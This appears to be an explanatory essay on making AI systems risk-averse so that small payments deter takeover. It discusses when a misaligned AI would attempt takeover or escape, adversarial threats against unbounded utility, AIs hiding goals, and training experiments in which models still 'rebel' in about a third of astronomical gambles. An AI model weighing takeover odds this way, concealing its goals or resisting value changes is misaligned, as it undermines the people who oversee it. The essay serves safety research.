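This is a reasonable answer if the worst outcome is having nothing. But suppose an adversary threatens to make a million red paperclips and then destroy the Earth, so that nobody can ever make blue ones to offset them. With α = 0.01, the AI would consider this so bad that it would give in to reduce the probability by one in a trillion. The threat could work even if it was barely credible, provided that obeying made the AI even slightly safer. Thornley suggests that developers could reward AIs for reporting threats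 or keep the AIs' values secret, which would make it hard to design a threat against them. These measures might make threats rarer, but the AI would still be vulnerable because its utility has no lower bound. An AI that valued only its own resources would be less vulnerable, because its worst outcome would be having nothing.

The critic also described a world in which an all-out war decides whether red paperclips fill the universe or disappear. Resources would be almost worthless to the AI until it had nearly enough to win, and then suddenly become very valuable, so its utility for resources would curve upwards over that range even if its utility for paperclips never did. Thornley agreed that this would follow if winning the war were the only way to reduce the danger. He thought such a world unlikely, and argued that even a fairly small chance of limiting the damage with money would make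 the AI cautious again.

Over the years, the developers might stop paying the AI or fail to protect it. The critic thought this accumulated risk might eventually make escape the safer choice. Thornley replied that a CARA agent cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day, it earns that in 40 days. If the developers have a 1% chance per year of failing it, the risk over those 40 days is only about 0.1%, so an escape attempt with any substantial chance of failure looks worse. This reply is strongest if the AI can spend its pay straight away on something it values, because it then has no large savings for the developers to lose.

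### Whether risk-seeking AIs would be safer

A risk-averse AI might give people less warning of a takeover. In the forum discussion of Forethought's proposal, one critic argued that we may want AIs to be risk-seeking instead, because they would attempt takeovers that were very likely to fail, and those failures could lead people to reduce later risks. Risk-averse AIs might do nothing, or accept payment, until more powerful AIs could take over successfully.

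The trade is worthwhile only if people learn enough from a failed attempt. Suppose the risk of a later takeover is 20% if nobody sees an early attempt. An early attempt with a 1% chance of success reduces the overall risk if its failure would bring the later risk below about 19.2%. If the early attempt has a 10% chance of success, its failure must bring the later risk below about 11.1%.

Thornley replied that a risk-neutral AI might not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success were above about 1%, and that an attempt would probably have to get quite far to convince many people. Attempts that get far are also more likely to succeed. Even then, people might dismiss the incident as a malfunction at one company. This reply is good for risk-neutral AIs but weaker for truly risk-seeking ones. The agent with utility x² accepts the example gamble at a 0.01% chance of success, so its attempt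 could warn people at a much lower risk of takeover.

But a risk-seeking AI won't necessarily act early. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over today and expects a 50% chance next year. Success would bring the same prize at either time, and failure would have the same result, so whatever its attitude to risk, the AI should wait unless it thinks there is more than a 98% chance of losing the later opportunity. *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that waiting may be dangerous for an AI that is hiding its goals, which could lead weaker AIs to try sooner. The early warning would then come from the AI's fear of missing its chance rather than from a taste for risk.

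Payments can also produce evidence of misalignment. Developers could give an AI $1,000 to spend freely and see whether it buys paperclips. Thornley compares this to giving $10 million, with no strings attached, to an employee who claims to care only about the company. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether risk aversion would eliminate warning shots, MacAskill answered that paying AIs to reveal misalignment would have a similar effect to warning shots, without the damage.

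The critic expected people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than the results of a laboratory deal. That seems right for the general public, but researchers could repeat the spending test many times and couldn't safely repeat a takeover attempt. The critic also worried that very cautious AIs might be afraid to reveal anything, even for money. Still, the critic would probably choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones if developers could produce either, perhaps with some risk-neutral AIs for experiments.

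### Satisfying preferences an AI already has

Forethought's proposal requires training to change how much AIs want. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Alex Mallen wrote for the AI safety organization Redwood Research in March 2026, starts with preferences that training may have produced by accident. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task without caring about any further effect of the score. Developers could give it that score at almost no cost, on the condition that they haven't caught it undermining their control. Mallen compares such a preference to hunger, which is harmless when people have enough to eat but can drive almost anyone to steal when they don't.

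To find out what would satisfy an AI, Mallen proposes a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's tickets. Developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with some neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is indifferent. That reward then has a utility of 0.99, and an AI with only cheap preferences has no reason to attempt a takeover unless

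P_success > 0.99 × P_pay

If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers will keep their promise, it needs more than an 89% chance of success to prefer a takeover attempt. The same rule applies to the CARA agent, for which a payment of $394 has a utility of 0.98. Forethought's formula rearranges this condition to give the size of the payment.

The test may mislead developers about a real takeover attempt because it measures how the AI responds to stated odds, while in a takeover the AI would have to judge its own abilities. An AI that treats lotteries cautiously could still overestimate its chance of success. An AI may also refuse to reveal its preferences. When Mallen twice offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of this kind, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity once and rejected both options the other time.

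Other preferences may be impossible to satisfy with only a small amount of resources. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person with enough oxygen can still want to keep improving the world. An agent with both a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable overall.

An AI with an insatiable preference may still refuse to gamble on a takeover if it also has preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the easily satisfied preferences account for 90% of its possible utility, and the other 10% rises in proportion to its share of the universe. If its developers give it nothing, it will attempt a takeover at any chance of success. If they reliably satisfy the easy preferences, and a failed takeover would end this, it needs better than a 90% chance. If those preferences account for only 10% of its possible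 utility, a chance above 10% is enough. In either case, it will try to take the universe if the risk of failure is low enough.

Mallen warns that meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences could free it to concentrate on its more ambitious ones, just as a well-fed population has more energy to organize a rebellion. Meeting those preferences could also make the AI work less hard. Forethought argues that diminishing utility from money doesn't imply less effort, because a utility curve describes choices between gambles. But an AI that finds effort unpleasant, as people often do, may well do less once it has most of what it wants.

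Redwood Research's proposal would also deprive researchers of natural examples of misbehaviour. Mallen considers this a significant drawback, but doesn't recommend increasing near-term risk to obtain them.

### The example gamble under every attitude

The table shows how high p must be before an agent with each attitude gives up a sure 1% for a chance p of everything. A digit of π decides the gamble in the first case and a quantum device in a many-worlds universe in the second. Unless stated otherwise in the table, utility is linear, losing leaves the agent alive with nothing, and nothing of value exists elsewhere.

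| Attitude | Threshold with a digit of π | Threshold with a quantum device |
|---|---|---|
| Utility x² | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Linear utility | 1% | 1% |
| Linear, but minds the necessary acts as much as losing 20% of everything | 21% | 21% |
| Square-root utility | 10% | 10% |
| Logarithmic utility | never | never |
| 1 − e^(−10x) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 − e^(−100x) | 63% | 63% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | almost 100% | almost 100% |
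| Satiated at 1%, with that share secure | never | never |
| Satiated at 1%, with that share 99% secure and everything 99.9% secure | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Cheap preferences 90%, linear 10% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Probabilities squared | 10% | 10% |
| Maxmin, using the lowest plausible p | 1% | 1% |
| Square root of the total across branches | 10% | 1% |
| Square root of the total, with 100 times as much elsewhere | 1.002% | 1% |
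| 1 − e^(−100x) of the total across branches | 63% | 1% |
| Every branch counts equally | 1% | depends on how one counts |
| Only the worst-off successor counts | 1% | never |
| Only the median successor counts | 1% | 50% |
| Only the best-off successor counts | 1% | 0% |
| Survivors' average, if losing kills | undefined | 0% |
| Death as bad as winning is good, if losing kills | 50.5% | 50.5% |

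## What risk attitudes language models have, and whether training can set them

Forethought's deals require an AI whose utility levels off early, but developers don't write a utility function into a language model. They train it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, and any attitude to risk is a by-product. Researchers have to infer that attitude from the model's choices, mostly between hypothetical gambles, and some have also tried to change it.

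### Lotteries and expected utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model may answer differently when the options swap places, so they asked each question repeatedly in both orders. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is

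P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model picks x 84% of the time, for example, the two means are one standard deviation of the combined noise apart.

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as even odds of $100 or nothing, among the options. This gave each lottery its own utility, which they compared with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including for events whose probabilities the models had to work out for themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

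More capable models thus come closer to having utility that is linear in probability. This doesn't make them linear in amounts. When the same study compared different quantities of a good, such as lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted very well:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On this curve, an even chance of 10 or 1,000 units is worth the same as 100 units for certain, although the gamble averages 505.

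But the curve may not describe an attitude to risk. The scale of these utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses, and 10 lives are easier to tell from 20 than 1,010 are from 1,020. A model that chooses less consistently between large numbers would produce a flattening curve even if it had no aversion to gambling with lives. To rule this out, we would need to check that the same curve predicts the model's choices between gambles over numbers of lives.

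### How cautious current models are

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured risk attitudes more directly. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, and fitted the choices with

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. In their sample question, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B has 12% and 20%. In percentage points, A scores 5 − 125β and B scores 12 − 544β, so a model prefers A if its β is above about 0.017.

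All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so models from different companies choose different portfolios from the same menu. We can't extend the fitted curves to very large stakes because the formula corresponds to a utility of r − βr² for a return of r, which peaks at r = 1/(2β). With β at 0.017, utility would fall as returns rose above about 30%.

The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. But when the two portfolios were identical, six of the seven models with public weights tended to prefer the first. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly many models preferred one of those two, though it seldom changed which one they preferred. (Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from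 von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) The finding that the models are risk-averse is therefore more reliable than any exact estimate of how risk-averse they are.

Buchanan and Foster required each model to answer with a single token, which leaves no room for reasoning. They compare the results to fast, intuitive human judgements. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compare 20 models and find that reasoning and conversational models make different risky choices, so results from one kind may not carry over to the other. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* finds that most of the models it examined are risk-neutral, and reports that instructions to be more or less open to experience changed the risks several of them took.

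Ordinary safety training may explain some of the caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. They warn that this caution can discourage worthwhile risks.

A model may turn down an investment because it dislikes risk or because it thinks the investment will probably fail. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the two by measuring first how risky a model thinks a situation is and then how it acts on that belief. The distinction matters for takeover because a risk-averse AI may still rebel if it overestimates its chances of success.

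### Caution and recklessness from a limited budget

An agent with linear utility can also look cautious or reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize their expected total reward but must stop when their budget runs out.

In one of their games, the player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. With the gold coin, the player is equally likely to win or lose $10, so on average it pays nothing. A player who goes broke owes nothing more but can't continue.

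With three rounds to play, the gold coin is the better first choice. Losing costs the player only $1, and winning leaves $11 to play with. If the player then plays the later rounds optimally, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, a player who goes broke in the first round gives up too much in later gains. Taking silver every time guarantees $11, while tossing the gold coin once and then taking silver averages only $10.

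The limit on losses makes the agent reckless when little time remains, and the risk of having to stop makes it careful when it has a long future to protect. Neither effect requires a curved utility function. Both disappear when the budget is large enough to cover any run of losses, which in the three-round game means more than $30.

This can make an AI act against the interests of the people it works for. Jarne Ornia and colleagues imagine an assistant that loses its user if total satisfaction falls to zero. It has 10 points of satisfaction left and one more answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better for the user, averaging a gain of 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than its remaining 10 points, so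 it values the moderate answer at 8 and the extreme one at 9, and gives the extreme one.

They also tried the coin game on five language models, as an illustration rather than a proper experiment. All five took silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models took gold when they could reason at length. They took silver when told to reason as little as possible, as did the two models without extended reasoning. The prompt told every model to maximize expected returns, so the silver choices in the short game were mistakes. Some apparent risk aversion in language models may likewise be a failure to calculate, which better reasoning would remove.

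### Training on small gambles

Developers can also train a model to be cautious. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match several target values of β, and its later portfolio choices matched them with high precision. But those choices resembled the ones in training. Developers who want to prevent a takeover need the model to stay cautious at stakes they could never offer in training.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to choose like a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar, using gambles with prizes of at most $100, and then offered it gambles with astronomically large prizes. The prompts explain that $10⁷⁰, for example, stands for 10⁶⁰ times whatever $10 billion can buy today, because models otherwise respond that such sums make no sense. One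 option, called "Cooperate", offers a better chance of a smaller prize, and another, called "Rebel", offers a worse chance of a vast one.

They compared several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses 600 pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the risk-averse answer over the one with the higher expected payoff.
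- Tie training is supervised fine-tuning in which 300 of the 1,000 questions have two or three options that are exactly equally good.
- Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

Tie training is meant to stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* gives the example of a model trained to recommend hotels on data where street numbers happen to correlate with good ratings. The model may then use the street number as a guide to quality. Training it on pairs of equally good hotels with different street numbers teaches it to ignore the number.

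The abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML gives slightly different results from the July 2026 paper of the same title. The table shows each version's figures for how often the model chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes.

| Method | July 2026 paper | ICML abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 2.45% |
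| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 65% |
| Tie training | 70% | 67% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | mixed results |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned caution carries over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and found similar effects in four other models. Tie training did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. According to the ICML abstract, steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on a Llama model, but *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports reliable effects from vectors found by a different method. The ranking of the other methods is also unsettled, since a summary of *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that DPO shifted risk attitudes more than supervised fine-tuning did.

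Qwen3-8B was one of the twelve risk-averse models in Buchanan and Foster's study, so its 2% starting rate doesn't mean that it was risk-neutral before training. One of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and offers two gambles that could wipe it out. In effect, the model chooses between an 86% chance of ending up with $98,000 and a 78% chance of ending up with $960,000. An agent with square-root utility strongly prefers the second, which it values at 764 against 269 for the first. Only an agent whose utility has practically levelled off by $98,000 prefers the first. The benchmark therefore tests for extreme caution, the kind that makes cheap deals possible.

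Caution learned in low-stakes training might not carry over to higher stakes. An agent whose utility follows the CARA curve up to $100 and is linear above that would answer every training question correctly, because no prize in training exceeds $100. At astronomical stakes, it would behave almost exactly like a linear agent. Low-stakes training can't distinguish this curve from the intended one, so the result depends on which pattern the model happens to learn.

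A 70% rate of cooperation is also far too low for a safety measure. The best models still rebelled in about a third of the astronomical gambles. A model that independently rebelled 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. To keep the total risk below 1% over a hundred opportunities, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the behaviour isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

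Training was more successful with a model that scores other models' answers. It gave risk-averse reasoning a higher score than risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time. Recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one, but such a model could supply the rewards for further training.

The caution also partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Caution about computing time is useful because an AI could use that time to pursue its own goals. Caution about lives saved could be harmful. For example, an agent with α = 0.01 per life would prefer a 51% chance of saving 400 people to a 50% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

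### Training a character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion without using the benchmark's questions. They wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements about what the model is like. According to one statement, money, computing power and other assets have steeply diminishing value for the model. According to another, which begins "I am risk-averse, not timid", the model still accepts small risks when they are clearly worthwhile.

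The training used two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about topics such as personal finance, charitable grants and the allocation of computing power. The teacher, an unchanged copy with the constitution in its prompt, estimated how likely it would have been to write each part of the student's answer. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student would act as if it too had the constitution in its prompt. None of the questions offered a choice between two options with stated probabilities.

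They tested two sizes of Qwen model and two of Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the original benchmark, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers. The Qwen students improved much less, even though their teachers followed the constitution just as well. The Gemma students hardly changed over roughly the first two million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so the method would have appeared to fail in a shorter experiment.

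In all four models, a constitution worked better when it described what the model is like than when it gave rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format of the questions. They hid the choice inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let it divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. The best Qwen students made the risk-averse choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, while Qwen models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods did so in 46% to 57%. On Gemma, however, those methods did at least as well as character training.

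The models trained on menus often failed when there was no menu, answering in the style of their training examples and putting the whole budget into the gamble. They had apparently learned how to answer one kind of question rather than a general preference. The Qwen results for character training are better evidence of a general preference, though they somewhat overstate the effect because they come from the best of twelve constitutions for each model.

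An agent can also achieve a high rate of safe choices by being too cautious. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, so the intended agent prefers the gamble to a sure $37 but not to a sure $39. On questions near the point of indifference, the larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. Forethought doesn't expect training to produce an exact utility curve, and a rough tendency to prefer modest, likely payments might be enough for a deal. But an AI that is much too cautious might turn to small thefts.

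Character training had one consistent side effect, a stronger preference for immediate rewards in all four models. This could make an AI less interested in a takeover whose rewards were years away, but it would also make promises of future pay less effective. If an AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the daily wage needed to match $394 now would be five times as high. That wage would still be cheap, but a long delay before payment would be a bigger problem.

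Other changes were smaller. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. Agreement with evidential decision theory fell slightly in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues think the fall suits risk-averse AIs, because Wilkinson's argument about copies gives evidentialists a reason to move towards risk neutrality.

### From imaginary gambles to real ones

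Zhang and colleagues ask the model to imagine that it has become an artificial agent with a bank account and can spend its winnings however it likes. A bad choice has no consequences for the model. Its answer may reflect the preferences it would have in that situation, or only its prediction of what a cautious character would write.

A failure on such a question is more informative than a success. If a model rebels even when the question states the odds and lists the options, there is little reason to trust it with a real opportunity. If it cooperates, it has shown that it can recognize and choose the cautious option. But in a real takeover attempt, the AI would have to notice the opportunity and estimate its own chances of success, probably while working on some other task.

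Some evidence suggests that the preferences models show in forced choices carry over to other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves many exceptions. Asking models directly about their values may be less reliable than using forced choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, but it may deny this if asked.

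More capable AIs may also be harder to test. Zhang and colleagues expect that future systems might recognize fake gambles, in which case developers would have to offer real resources in training. Developers would then keep the prizes small for reasons of cost and safety, so the AI would still have to generalize from small stakes to enormous ones. Larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study were more opposed to future changes in their values, though the study didn't find them actively resisting such changes. If that pattern continues, risk aversion may be easier to train into an AI before it becomes very capable.
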